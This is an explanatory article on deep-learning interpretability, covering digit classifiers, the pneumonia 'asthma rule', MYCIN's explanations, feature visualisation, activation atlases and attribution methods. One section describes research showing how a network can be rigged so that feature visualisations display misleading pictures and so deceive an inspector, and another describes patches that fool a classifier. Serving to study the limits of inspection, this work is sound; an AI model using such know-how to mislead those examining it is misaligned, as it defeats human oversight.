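# Visualising and Explaining Deep Learning Models, and the Idea of Artificial Understanding

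## Why is a trained neural network hard to understand?

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) behind today's chatbots, image recognisers and speech recognisers. A deep learning model is a neural network, which is a large calculation. Engineers choose its general form, and an automatic procedure called training then adjusts thousands, millions or billions of numbers inside it until its outputs are right on a large set of examples. The finished model may work very well even though its makers cannot tell why it gave a particular answer. Explainable AI, also known as interpretability, is the field that tries to explain such answers with pictures, diagrams or sentences. People also use its tools in the related debate about whether a model can itself understand anything.

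### A small image classifier

Neural networks are usually taught with the example of recognising handwritten digits. 3Blue1Brown's online mathematics lesson *But what is a Neural Network?* uses a network that takes a grey picture 28 pixels wide and 28 high, given as 784 brightness values between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The network consists of layers of units, also called neurons, and each unit holds one number, its activation. The input layer has 784 units, one per pixel. The output layer has ten, one per digit, and their activations are the class scores. The network's answer is the digit with the highest score. Between the input and output layers are two hidden layers of 16 units each, a size chosen partly because it fitted on the screen.

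Every unit after the input layer computes its activation from the layer before. For a unit in the first hidden layer the formula is

$$a = \sigma(w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + \dots + w_{784}\, p_{784} + b)$$

where the $p$'s are the pixel values and the $w$'s are the unit's weights, one for each incoming connection. A positive weight means that a bright pixel pushes the activation up, and a negative weight means that it pushes the activation down. The bias $b$ sets how large the sum must be before the unit responds much, and $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The first hidden layer needs 784 × 16 weights and 16 biases, the second needs 272 numbers and the output layer 170, so the whole network comes to 13,002.

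Training finds values for those 13,002 numbers. The computer runs a labelled digit through the network and measures how far the ten scores are from the right answer. It then works out the gradient, which is how fast the error changes when each number changes slightly, and moves every number a small step in the direction that reduces the error. After enough of these steps, the scores are mostly right. The same arithmetic can also give the gradient of one of the ten scores, which is how fast that score changes when each pixel changes slightly. Many heatmap methods, which colour the parts of an image that mattered, start from this second gradient.

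3Blue1Brown's *Analyzing our neural network* tests the hope that the first hidden layer of a digit classifier would detect small edges and the second would combine them into loops and lines. The 784 weights of each first-layer unit can be displayed as a 28 by 28 picture. The trained network classifies about 96% of new digits correctly, yet these pictures look almost random, with some loose blobs and no edges. The network also confidently classified an image of pure noise as a 5.

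A language model of the kind behind chatbots arranges the same ingredients differently, in a design called a transformer. Its input is text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token becomes a long list of numbers. Every layer updates these lists in two steps. First, an operation called attention brings in information from other tokens, in proportions that the network computes afresh for each text. Then ordinary units process each list separately. The class scores at the end cover every token in the vocabulary instead of ten digits. Software picks a high-scoring token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. Such a model has billions of weights. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in April 2025 that nobody can say in any detail why such a system chooses one word over another, or why it sometimes makes mistakes on a task it normally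 gets right.

### Why the weights are not an explanation

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that a researcher has every weight, operation and activation in a network, which would normally count as a complete description, and still cannot say how the network tells a cat from a dog. The code that defines and trains such a network can take fewer than 100 lines, and students follow it without much trouble, so the difficulty lies in what training produces.

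A trained network is hard to understand partly because of its size. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) reports that ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 50 million learned numbers and performs about ten billion arithmetic operations on a single image. But the digit network is already hard to understand with 13,002 learned numbers, so size can't be the only reason. Another is the squeezing function $\sigma$, which makes the effect of a pixel depend on the other pixels. Brightening one spot may raise a unit's activation a good deal in one image and hardly at all in another, where that activation is already close to 1. A weight therefore has no fixed meaning independent of the image. Without $\sigma$, the layers would reduce to one weighted sum per digit, and anyone could read off what each pixel added to each score. Training also rewards only correct outputs,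 so hidden units need not correspond to anything people have a word for.

Lillicrap and Kording suspect a deeper obstacle, which they describe in terms of compression. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found an equally short set of rules for Go. Recognising everyday objects may be more like Go, because it requires knowing so many arbitrary details. Their example is balloons, which are made of rubber or foil and are often held by children or clowns. These facts don't follow from any general principle. If a network works because it has absorbed many such details, any description short enough to understand will leave out much of what makes it work.

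This is a conjecture, and Lillicrap and Kording accept that someone may still find a useful intermediate language for describing trained networks. They think such a language should let a programmer write a powerful network directly, without training. Many people who want an explanation are asking for much less. There might be a short explanation of why a patient received a particular risk score even if there is none for the model as a whole.

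### The asthma rule

A medical project from the mid-1990s remains the standard illustration of what can go wrong. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, told the story in 2015. The aim was to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks gave the best predictions. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method that gives each attribute a single weight. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived; guessing gives 0.5.)

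The team was also testing a less accurate method that produced readable rules, and one of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used the pattern to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatics the treatment that was keeping them alive. Testing on held-back records could not reveal the danger, since those patients had received the same care.

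The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned the asthma pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthmatics. They still rejected the networks and chose logistic regression, because they could not find out what else might need correcting. For example, the networks might also have rated pregnant women as low risk because they too had received aggressive treatment.

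That worry turned out to be reasonable. Two decades later Caruana and colleagues trained a readable model on records of 14,199 pneumonia patients from the same project. It has the form

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

The left side is the predicted risk on a suitable scale, and the right side is a plain sum. Each attribute $x_j$, such as age or heart rate, contributes through its own curve $f_j$, which a doctor can see on a graph, and ten selected pairs of attributes contribute through small coloured grids. The asthma pattern appeared again. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason. The 1990s rules had given no warning about chest pain. An expert can repair such a model by deleting or redrawing a curve.

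Whether the asthma curve is an error depends on what the model is used for. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, observes that an insurer forecasting deaths under current treatment would want to keep it. However, nobody looked inside the original networks to confirm that they had learned the pattern. The case shows the value of having a readable model beside an unreadable one, but not that anyone can explain the unreadable one.

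### Four reasons to want explanations

Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, used the pneumonia case in an influential argument for explaining deep networks themselves. Their first reason is verification. Where mistakes are serious, an expert should be able to check what a prediction is based on, as a doctor could with the asthma rule. The second is improvement, since finding a model's weaknesses is the first step to fixing them. They add that two models can be equally accurate while relying on very different features of the input, so choosing between them requires some understanding of how they work internally.

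Their third reason is learning from the system. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played a decisive move against the champion Lee Sedol that the expert Fan Hui called "not a human move". Players could study it afterwards. Scientists would like to learn in the same way from models that predict the properties of a drug or a material, because they usually care more about the underlying law than about the prediction.

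The last reason is legal. If a bank's model refuses someone a loan, that person may want to know why, and Samek and colleagues read new European Union rules as granting a "right to explanation". In *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Samek and Müller (2019) attributed this right to Articles 13, 14 and 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, but conceded that it was not yet clear how the requirement would work in practice.

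The loan applicant needs a true account of one decision, and that account can be short. The pneumonia team wanted assurance that the model contained nothing else harmful, which is much harder to provide.

### Explanation before deep learning

People wanted programs to explain themselves before deep learning existed. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, an expert system for infections. Expert systems are programs that reason with rules obtained from human specialists. Its builders recall in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* that explanation began as a debugging aid, when Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the rule in use. The group realised that an English translation would also help physicians, and Randall Davis then developed the feature into two commands, WHY and HOW.

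Scott, Clancey and colleagues print a sample session with MYCIN in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. The program prompts the user to enter whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the user types WHY. MYCIN then displays a message that the answer will help determine the category of the organism, along with the rule that connects the two. Typing WHY again shows the next goal up, which is to identify the organism. Typing HOW traces the reasoning back down to the evidence, and for a fact the user entered earlier, the program prints "You said so". In the group's later survey of 200 physicians, good explanations ranked as the most important requirement for such a program.

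The explanations were accurate because they printed the rule the program had run, but they could leave out the reason for it. William Clancey tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. His *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* gives the example of a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but the program contained none of this information. Clancey adds that physicians often could not justify the rules they followed either.

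Neural networks contain no explicit rules to read, so in the 1990s researchers tried to extract some. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) presented TREPAN, a method that queries a trained network and uses its answers to grow a decision tree, a branching series of simple tests that approximates the network. Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* derived if-then rules instead. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle published a critical survey of this work in 1995, *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*. The web overview *Understanding the data* lists fidelity to the network and comprehensibility as separate criteria for extracted rules, and in practice there is a trade-off between them. A later method, DeepRED, produces trees that follow a deep network closely, but Gilpin and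 colleagues note that the trees can become very large.

In the 2010s DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, set up an explainable AI programme to develop models that people could understand without much loss of performance. Its manager, David Gunning, summed up the problem in a chart described in the Nautilus article *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?*. The chart placed deep networks at one end, as the most accurate and least understandable models, and decision trees at the other. This trade-off does not always hold. On the pneumonia records, the readable model was the most accurate of the five that Caruana and colleagues compared in 2015, with an AUC of 0.858 against 0.843 for logistic regression, and Caruana judged it as good as the best of the old neural networks. But those records consisted of 46 attributes with medical names, whereas a single pixel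 in an image has no meaning on its own, so a curve showing its contribution would not help people understand the model.

### What makes an explanation good

The pneumonia model's readability is built in, because its curves are the model. Most work on deep networks has to settle for post hoc explanation, made after training for a model that was not built to be readable. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, distrusts the practice. A complex model may have many explanations, she told Nautilus, and "Do you just pick the one you 'want' to be correct?"

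Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes how a model behaves in general, as the full set of pneumonia curves does. A local explanation explains one output, for example by listing how much age, asthma and the other factors each added to one patient's score.

Rudin's question is about faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the model actually computes. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. Suppose a program had attributed a low score from one of the 1990s networks to the patient's youth and normal blood pressure. A doctor would have found that explanation plausible, but it would have been unfaithful if the score really came from the asthma entry. A printout of every weight and operation would be completely faithful but would convince no one. Gilpin and colleagues warn that because people favour simple descriptions, researchers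 who rely on human ratings may end up building persuasive systems instead of transparent ones.

Simulatability, a third measure, is how well a person can predict the model's output on new inputs. Accurate predictions don't necessarily show that the person understands the model, since someone who knows nothing about the digit network can predict its answer about 96% of the time just by reading the digit. The informative cases are those in which the model makes a mistake or is given an unusual input, like the noise image that it labelled a 5.

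All three measures concern what a person understands about a model, which is separate from what the model understands about its subject. A reader could easily understand MYCIN's tetracycline rule, yet the program contained nothing about bones or teeth. A neural network might instead have a rich internal picture of disease and treatment that nobody can read. Or it might be hard to read and also understand little, as with the digit network, which 3Blue1Brown concludes from the noise test can recognise digits but cannot draw them. Good answers are not enough to establish whether a model has artificial understanding. The 1990s networks predicted deaths very well, but from a pattern that reflected how hospitals treated asthma, so finding out what a prediction rests on requires looking inside the model.

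## How can we picture what part of a network responds to?

In the digit network, weights make useful pictures only in the first hidden layer. A unit in the second hidden layer has just 16 weights, one for each unit in the layer before it, and arranging them in a square would show nothing. With feature visualisation, researchers instead look for images that give a unit a high activation. They can search for these images in a collection of photographs or generate them from noise using the gradient.

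Most of this work concerns convolutional networks, the usual design for image recognition in the 2010s. A unit in a convolutional layer connects to a small patch of the layer below, and the network applies the same weights at every position in the image. Each unit therefore has a grid of activations (its feature map, or channel), with high values wherever its pattern occurs. The usual training set is ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Many of the best-known pictures come from GoogLeNet, or InceptionV1, which won the ImageNet classification contest in 2014. Its layers have names such as mixed4a.

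### Searching a collection of photographs

Researchers run the photographs through the network, record the unit's activation for each, and look at the ones with the highest values. This search is simple, but interpreting the results is harder. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, noted that it is unclear how many images to keep or how to combine them. The high activation may also come from a small part of each image, and it's not easy to tell which part by looking.

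Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, dealt with the last problem by running the network backwards, a method known as deconvolution. They chose one activation, set all the others in its layer to zero, and passed the result down towards the pixels. Some layers, called pooling layers, keep only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood. The method records the position of each maximum on the way up and puts the value back there on the way down. It then sets negative values to zero, as the network itself does, and spreads what remains over the layer below using flipped copies of the same weights. The final image resembles a fragment of the original photograph, containing mainly the structure that contributed to the activation.

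Zeiler and Fergus made these reconstructions for the nine strongest activations of each feature map. For one unit in the fifth layer, the nine image patches seemed to have little in common, but the reconstructions showed that the unit was responding to the grass in the background. They also slid a grey square over some test photographs and found that a unit's activation dropped sharply when the square covered the structure in its reconstruction, so the reconstructions did reflect what the unit was responding to. The pictures also showed that the first layer of the leading network of the time covered very coarse and very fine patterns with little in between. Using smaller filters and moving them in smaller steps made the network more accurate.

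Photographs are still a common way to examine a unit in a transformer, which divides an image into patches much as a language model divides text into tokens. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found that features in early layers often activate on only a few patches of an image, sometimes just one, so it displays the patches that activate a feature most strongly instead of whole images.

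A photograph usually contains several things, so it can be hard to tell which one a unit responds to. If most pictures of dogs in the collection also contain grass, a unit that responds to grass and one that responds to dogs could have similar top images. An image generated from scratch to activate a unit would, in principle, contain only what raises its activation.

### Generating an image by gradient ascent

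Training holds the images fixed and adjusts the weights. Activation maximisation holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image. In its general form the aim is to find

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x}\ \big[\,a(x) - \lambda R(x)\,\big]$$

where $a(x)$ is the activation of the chosen unit on image $x$, $R(x)$ is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural, and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts.

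Erhan and colleagues introduced the method with a simpler restriction, which was to fix the overall size of the image (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values). Otherwise, the procedure could keep raising the activation forever just by increasing the contrast. For digits, they began with a 28 by 28 image of random pixels. They computed the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to every pixel, moved each pixel a small step in the direction that raised the activation, and rescaled the pixel values so that the image's overall size matched the average for the training images. They repeated this until the activation stopped rising by much. For a first-layer unit, the result is a scaled copy of the unit's weights, so it matches the picture made by displaying those weights directly.

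For deeper units, nine random starts mostly led to the same pattern, which surprised the researchers. Some third-layer units produced shapes resembling digits. Each pattern activated its own unit much more than it activated most other units. But when the researchers moved from 12 by 12 patches of natural photographs to 20 by 20 patches, the runs no longer led to a single pattern. The researchers suspected that the method had worked so well only because their images were so simple.

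Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied it to a full ImageNet classifier. Instead of a hidden unit they maximised the score $S_c$ of a class $c$, with the penalty $\lambda\lVert x\rVert_2^2$, the sum of the squared pixel values. They started from an image of zeros and added the average training image at the end. They deliberately avoided maximising the probability that the network assigns to the class, which is

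$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

since the computer can increase $P_c$ by pushing down the scores of the other classes without making the image any more like class $c$. The resulting pictures were recognisable, but they mixed several aspects of a class in a single image.

Three Google employees, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), made the technique famous with *Inceptionism*. They generated an image of a banana from random noise, which worked well only if they required neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as they are in photographs. Their images of dumbbells all included a muscular arm, perhaps because no training image showed a dumbbell without someone holding it. This resembles the asthma rule, except that here a picture exposed the pattern inside a neural network.

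The same post introduced what became DeepDream. The user starts from an ordinary photograph and picks a whole layer instead of one unit. The objective is the sum of the squares of the layer's activations, $\sum_i a_i^2$. The gradient of each term is $2a_i$ times the gradient of $a_i$, so the most active units get the most weight. This creates a feedback loop. A cloud that slightly activates a bird unit becomes more birdlike, which activates the unit more, until a detailed bird appears in the sky. The network had trained mostly on images of animals, so it produced many animals. According to Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), the code "grew into a small art movement". DeepDream is less useful as an explanation, because the result depends on the starting photograph and on hundreds of units at once.

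### Noise, and what it takes to remove it

Without any penalty, gradient ascent on a modern network produces an image full of fine, meaningless patterns that strongly activate the unit. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, compare these patterns to optical illusions. The patterns are closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier give a wrong answer. The objective rewards only high activation, and training on photographs does not push a network to give low activations to patterns that never occur in photographs.

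Nobody fully understands why the patterns are so fine-grained, but part of the reason seems to be the way convolutional networks shrink an image. Many layers move their filters two or more pixels at a time, so some pixels fall under more filter positions than their neighbours and receive larger gradients. This creates a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, which builds up in the image over hundreds of steps.

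One remedy is to suppress fine detail directly, either by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels (total variation) or by blurring the image slightly after every step. This removes the noise, but it also removes real edges, so a unit that responds to sharp outlines or fine hair may appear to respond to something smooth. A bilateral filter, which is designed to preserve edges while blurring, reduces this problem.

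Another way to reduce the noise is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at random before each step. The noise depends on exact pixel positions, so these changes weaken its influence on the unit, while an eye or a wheel can still activate the unit after moving a few pixels. This works very well, but it assumes that anything worth seeing is insensitive to small movements. If a unit depends on a precise alignment, the method will hide that.

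The most realistic pictures come from learned priors, which restrict the search to images that a second network, trained to generate realistic pictures, can produce. It's then hard to tell which parts of a picture the unit responds to and which parts the generator added. If the picture for a unit shows a complete dog, the unit may respond to whole dogs, or it may respond to ears and the generator may have added the rest of the animal because the two usually appear together.

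Olah and colleagues avoided generators and instead described each image as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine. They scaled the waves so that the fine ones did not dominate, then adjusted the waves' strengths instead of the pixels. They also separated colours that tend to vary together. These changes affect the route that gradient ascent takes, but not which image has the highest activation. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether the changes only speed up the search or also lead to different results. Each image took 2,560 steps, and each step included shifting the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaling it by up to 5 per cent, rotating it by up to five degrees and shifting it again by a smaller amount. The results were much clearer than earlier ones and made it possible to go through GoogLeNet unit by unit.

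### Two units in GoogLeNet

For unit 143 in layer mixed4a, gradient ascent produces an image with two eyes and edges that curve downwards, like the top of a dog's head. This suggests that the unit detects dog heads, but one run gives only one image, and a unit may also respond to things that the image does not show.

To find them, Olah and colleagues generated several images together and added a term to the objective that rewards differences between the images. For each image, the term uses a table of how strongly every pair of channels is active in the same places, and it penalises similar tables. These tables capture textures and shapes regardless of where they are. For unit 143, some of the new images had no eyes and one had edges curving upwards, but they all had the texture of fur. The researchers then looked at photographs that activated the unit, which were broadly consistent with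 this. One showed a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur, which would be an odd thing for a dog-head detector to respond to.

The photographs were a necessary check because the diversity term, which pushes the generated images to differ from one another, sometimes adds unrelated details. Olah and colleagues give eyes as one example.

Unit 55 in layer mixed4e is harder to describe. Its diverse images show cats, foxes and car bodies, and so do the photographs that activate it. Cat faces and cars share no obvious property that most other objects lack, so the unit doesn't seem to represent a broader concept like fur. It is polysemantic, and its activation alone does not reveal which of these things is present. An engineer who labelled it "cat detector" would misread its response to cars.

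Units like this led Olah and colleagues to doubt that single units are the right thing to visualise. The alternative is to visualise directions. If a layer has 512 units, its activations on an image are 512 numbers, which define a point in a space with one axis per unit. A direction in that space can combine many units in fixed proportions, and the same optimisation works for it. When the researchers added a unit for black-and-white images to one for mosaics, they got a black-and-white mosaic. Random directions were often interpretable too, but less often than single units, which fitted the findings of Network Dissection, a method that matches units with labelled concepts. Olah and colleagues admitted that they had almost no idea how to choose meaningful directions. Sparse autoencoders later became the main tool for finding them. They are a response to superposition, the idea that a network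 represents more features in a layer than the layer has units.

### Maps of many activations

Another way to choose directions is to take the ones that real images produce. For *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) ran a million ImageNet photographs through GoogLeNet and recorded one layer's activations at one random position in each photograph. This gave a million points in a space of several hundred dimensions. A projection algorithm placed the points on a flat map, with similar activations close together. The researchers then drew a grid over the map, averaged the activations in each cell, and generated an image for each average.

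The atlas of layer mixed4c, in the middle of the network, shows animal heads in one corner, then fur and backs, then legs, then bare ground, which blends into beaches and water. People and text are on the far side. An atlas can also highlight the cells that support a class. In layer mixed4d, separate areas for windows, cranes and water support the class "fireboat", and the windows area supports "streetcar" even more strongly.

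The atlases also gave the researchers predictions to test. Comparing "grey whale" with "great white shark", they noticed a cell favouring the shark that looked like a baseball. Apparently the network was using one detector both for the red stitching on a ball and for a shark's teeth and pink mouth. When they pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the top answer changed to great white shark. A larger baseball changed it to baseball. In a wider test of ten such patches, each on 1,000 photographs, about two in five images switched to the intended class. Purpose-built adversarial patches work much more reliably, but people designed these patches by studying the atlases.

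The maps need careful reading, because no flat map can preserve all the distances between points in a high-dimensional space. In 512 dimensions, 513 points can all be equally far from one another, but on a sheet of paper only three can. One of the standard algorithms, t-SNE, works out for each point how likely every other point is to be its neighbour, then moves the points around the page until the neighbours there match as well as possible. It penalises separating close neighbours much more heavily than misplacing distant points. UMAP, which Carter and colleagues used for their full atlases, also mainly preserves local structure. Points close together on such a map are therefore probably similar, but the width of a gap between two clusters may mean nothing.

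Carter and colleagues traced paths across their atlas along which, for example, the number of people in the picture seemed to grow. They cautioned that a smooth path on the map may not be smooth in the original space. The layout also changes with the algorithm and its settings, and averaging within a cell can hide a feature. The same feature appears in unrelated places on the maps of different layers, and an atlas cannot show anything that the sampled photographs did not activate.

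### "Don't trust your eyes"

By the early 2020s many researchers were relying on generated images without knowing how far to trust them. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) examined this question in three ways in *Don't trust your eyes*.

They began by building networks that make feature visualisation misleading. Suppose one unit in GoogLeNet responds to feathers and another to doughnuts. The researchers trained a small extra classifier to distinguish photographs from the images that arise during feature visualisation, which is easy because those images start as noise and never come to look like photographs. They then added a unit that copies the feather unit when the classifier detects a photograph and the doughnut unit when it does not. The new unit responds to feathers in photographs, but the image generated for it shows a doughnut. By replacing the whole last layer in this way,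 they could make feature visualisation produce one unit's picture for another, or the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

Another version needs no classifier. Generated images tend to produce much larger activations than any photograph, so the researchers added components that stay at zero until the activation exceeds the highest level photographs reach. In one layer of another network, ResNet-50, all 512 units then produced nearly the same picture, and the network's accuracy did not change.

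Next they tested an unaltered GoogLeNet. If the generated image for "cat" explains how the network processes cats, it should activate roughly the same units in each layer as photographs of cats do. They measured this similarity layer by layer, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The score was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, which means the "cat" image was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph from another class, such as pizza, would be. The score rose only in the last third.

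Finally they asked what feature visualisation could guarantee even if it worked perfectly. Let $f(x)$ be the activation of a unit on image $x$. A perfect visualisation, $\Phi(f)$, provides the image with the highest activation, the image with the lowest, and the two values $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$. The user wants to predict $f(x)$ for a new image. Someone who ignores the pictures and always guesses the midpoint will never be wrong by more than half the range. According to the theorem, no rule $D$ for turning visualisations into predictions can promise anything better. For every unit $f$ there is another possible unit $f'$ with exactly the same visualisation, for which

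$$\max_{x}\ \big|\,f'(x) - D(\Phi(f'))(x)\,\big| \;\ge\; \frac{f'_{\max}-f'_{\min}}{2}$$

Knowing where a function peaks tells us little about the rest of it. Two units could share the same ideal image of a dog, even if one responds moderately to anything furry and the other to almost nothing else. A companion theorem shows that the pictures cannot even guarantee a correct prediction of whether a unit's response to a new image will be nearer its maximum or its minimum. Knowing that the function is a trained neural network doesn't help. For a guarantee, we would need to know much more, for example that the function is a straight line in a single variable.

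People who work with these images can answer some of these objections. Nobody builds a doughnut circuit by accident, and Geirhos and colleagues agree that the scenario may rarely be plausible. It matters mainly when the model's owner has something to hide, which is a good reason for a regulator not to rely on the method. The theorem is a worst-case result, which proves that a troublesome unit could exist but doesn't show how common such units are in networks trained in practice. It also assumes that the user has only the two extreme images, whereas the analysis of unit 143 used several diverse images and then a range of photographs. Geirhos and colleagues recommend combining generated images with photographs, though they add that a determined adversary can manipulate the choice of photographs too.

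Their test of the unaltered network is harder to answer, because the mismatch extends beyond the early layers and well into layers that supposedly respond to parts of objects. A defender can point out that an image crowded with cat faces on no particular background is bound to activate early layers differently, and that the test covered only one network, one layer of class scores and the 2017 recipe. The baseball experiment is some evidence in the other direction, since a generated picture led people to a correct prediction about altered photographs. But that picture was made by averaging activations produced by real photographs, not by pushing a single unit to its maximum. Geirhos and colleagues advise using the images to get ideas about what a unit does and confirming them by other means, which seems about right.

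### Feature visualisation in 2025 and 2026

The older methods are still in use, often on things other than single units. *Probing the Probes* (2025) applied the 2017 method to directions that stand for concepts such as "cat" or "pool table", and *SALVE* (2025) applied activation maximisation, with a total variation penalty and random transformations, to the features of a sparse autoencoder. Researchers in specialist fields use these methods too. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026) made both kinds of picture for networks that classify tissue samples, and *Investigation of cardinality classification for bacterial colony counting using explainable artificial intelligence* (2026) generated images for the filters of a network that counts bacterial colonies.

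The 2017 recipe fails on newer and deeper image classifiers. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) found in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that its images for a vision transformer contained far more fine detail than photographs do, and that adding more random transformations did not help. Their method, MACO, treats an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (where its peaks fall). People recognise objects mainly from the phase. MACO therefore fixes all the magnitudes at their average over real photographs and adjusts only the phases, so fine detail cannot dominate the image. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO to picture the units behind a prediction, as a step towards describing them in words.

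When applied to large networks, MACO still produces images with many repeated patterns. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) had ResNet-50 classify images that different methods had generated to represent its classes. The network assigned only 21% of the images from the 2017 approach and 29% of MACO's to the intended class. These methods raise the intended class's score, but other classes' scores can rise too, and the researchers think that irrelevant features in the images misled the network.

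VITAL matches an image's activations to those of real images instead of maximising them. It collects reference images, such as photographs of a class or the patches that most activate a unit, and records how the activations in several layers are distributed. It then adjusts a new image until its activations have a similar distribution. An "ear" channel is high in only a few places in a photograph of a dog, so an image covered in ears is no longer a good match. ResNet-50 classified 99.9% of VITAL's images as intended. CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, recognised 67% of them, compared with 13% of MACO's images and 69% of real photographs. Using reference images brings back some of the problems of photographs, because they also include things that often accompany a feature, such as the grass around a beak. To reduce this problem, VITAL weights each activation by its estimated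 relevance to the unit.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat the choice between realistic and strongly activating images as a matter of degree. In place of a single best image they draw samples from

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability of $x$ as a natural image and $s(x)$ is the activation of the feature. With $\beta = 0$ the samples are ordinary pictures that have nothing to do with the feature, and as $\beta$ grows they activate it more strongly and become less typical. A diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a picture in many small steps, supplies $p$, and the method adds a push from the feature's gradient at each step.

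Zhou and colleagues tested this on 100 features that a variant of a sparse autoencoder had found in DINOv3, a recent vision model. Four people rated how clearly each set of images conveyed a shared meaning, on a scale from 1 to 4, without knowing which method had produced it. The new method averaged 2.92 and MACO averaged 1.92, at similar levels of activation. However, a generator again supplies part of the picture, and the researchers accept that it may favour natural-looking images and miss unnatural patterns that the model uses.

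## Which parts of an input led to the output?

Attribution methods explain a single output by dividing the credit for it among the parts of the input, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a sentence. Each part gets a number, and a heatmap shows these numbers as colours. Feature visualisation, by contrast, is used to study what a unit responds to in general.

Two methods can produce different heatmaps for the same model and image without either containing a mistake, because they answer different questions. A network with one unit and two inputs is enough to show this:

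$$f(x_1, x_2) = \max(0,\; 2x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

The weights are 2 and 1, and the bias is −1. The function $\max(0,\cdot)$, known as ReLU, serves the same purpose as $\sigma$ in the digit network. It keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. For the input (1, 1), the sum is 2, so the output is 2. Many methods also need a baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of information. Here the baseline is (0, 0), where the sum is −1 and the output is 0.

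| Method | Question | Credit for $x_1$ | Credit for $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast does the output change when this input changes slightly? | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Occlusion | How far does the output drop when this input alone returns to its baseline value? | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | What share of the unit's sum came from this input? | 2, 4/3 or 3/2 | 1, 2/3 or 1/2 | 3 or 2 |
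| Integrated gradients | How much does this input add while all inputs move together from the baseline? | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2 |
| Shapley values | How much does this input add on average when the inputs switch on one at a time? | 3/2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| LIME | What weight does this input get in a simple formula fitted to the model's outputs? | 2 or 3/2 | 1 or 1/2 | 3 or 2 |

Without the bias and the ReLU, the function would be $2x_1 + x_2$, the output would be 3, and every row would be 2 and 1. The methods differ only in how they attribute the −1.

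### What would change the score

At (1, 1) the sum is well above zero, so the ReLU passes on small changes in full. Raising $x_1$ by 0.01 raises the output by 0.02, and raising $x_2$ by 0.01 raises it by 0.01. The gradient is therefore (2, 1).

Simonyan and colleagues used the gradient of a class score to make heatmaps of photographs. A deep network's score is far from a plain weighted sum of the pixels, but very close to a particular image $I_0$ it behaves almost like one:

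$$S_c(I) \approx w \cdot I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Each pixel has three values in $w$, for red, green and blue, and the heatmap shows the largest absolute value. Computing the heatmap takes one backward pass through the network. The researchers used these maps to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, but they had trained their network only on class labels, with no information about where the objects were.

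Gradients of deep networks are noisy, however. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), Samek, Montavon and colleagues ran frames from a video of a weightlifter through the image classifier VGG-16. The score for "barbell" changed gradually, but its gradient changed abruptly from one frame to the next. The SmoothGrad method reduces this noise by averaging the gradient over many copies of the image, each with a little random noise added.

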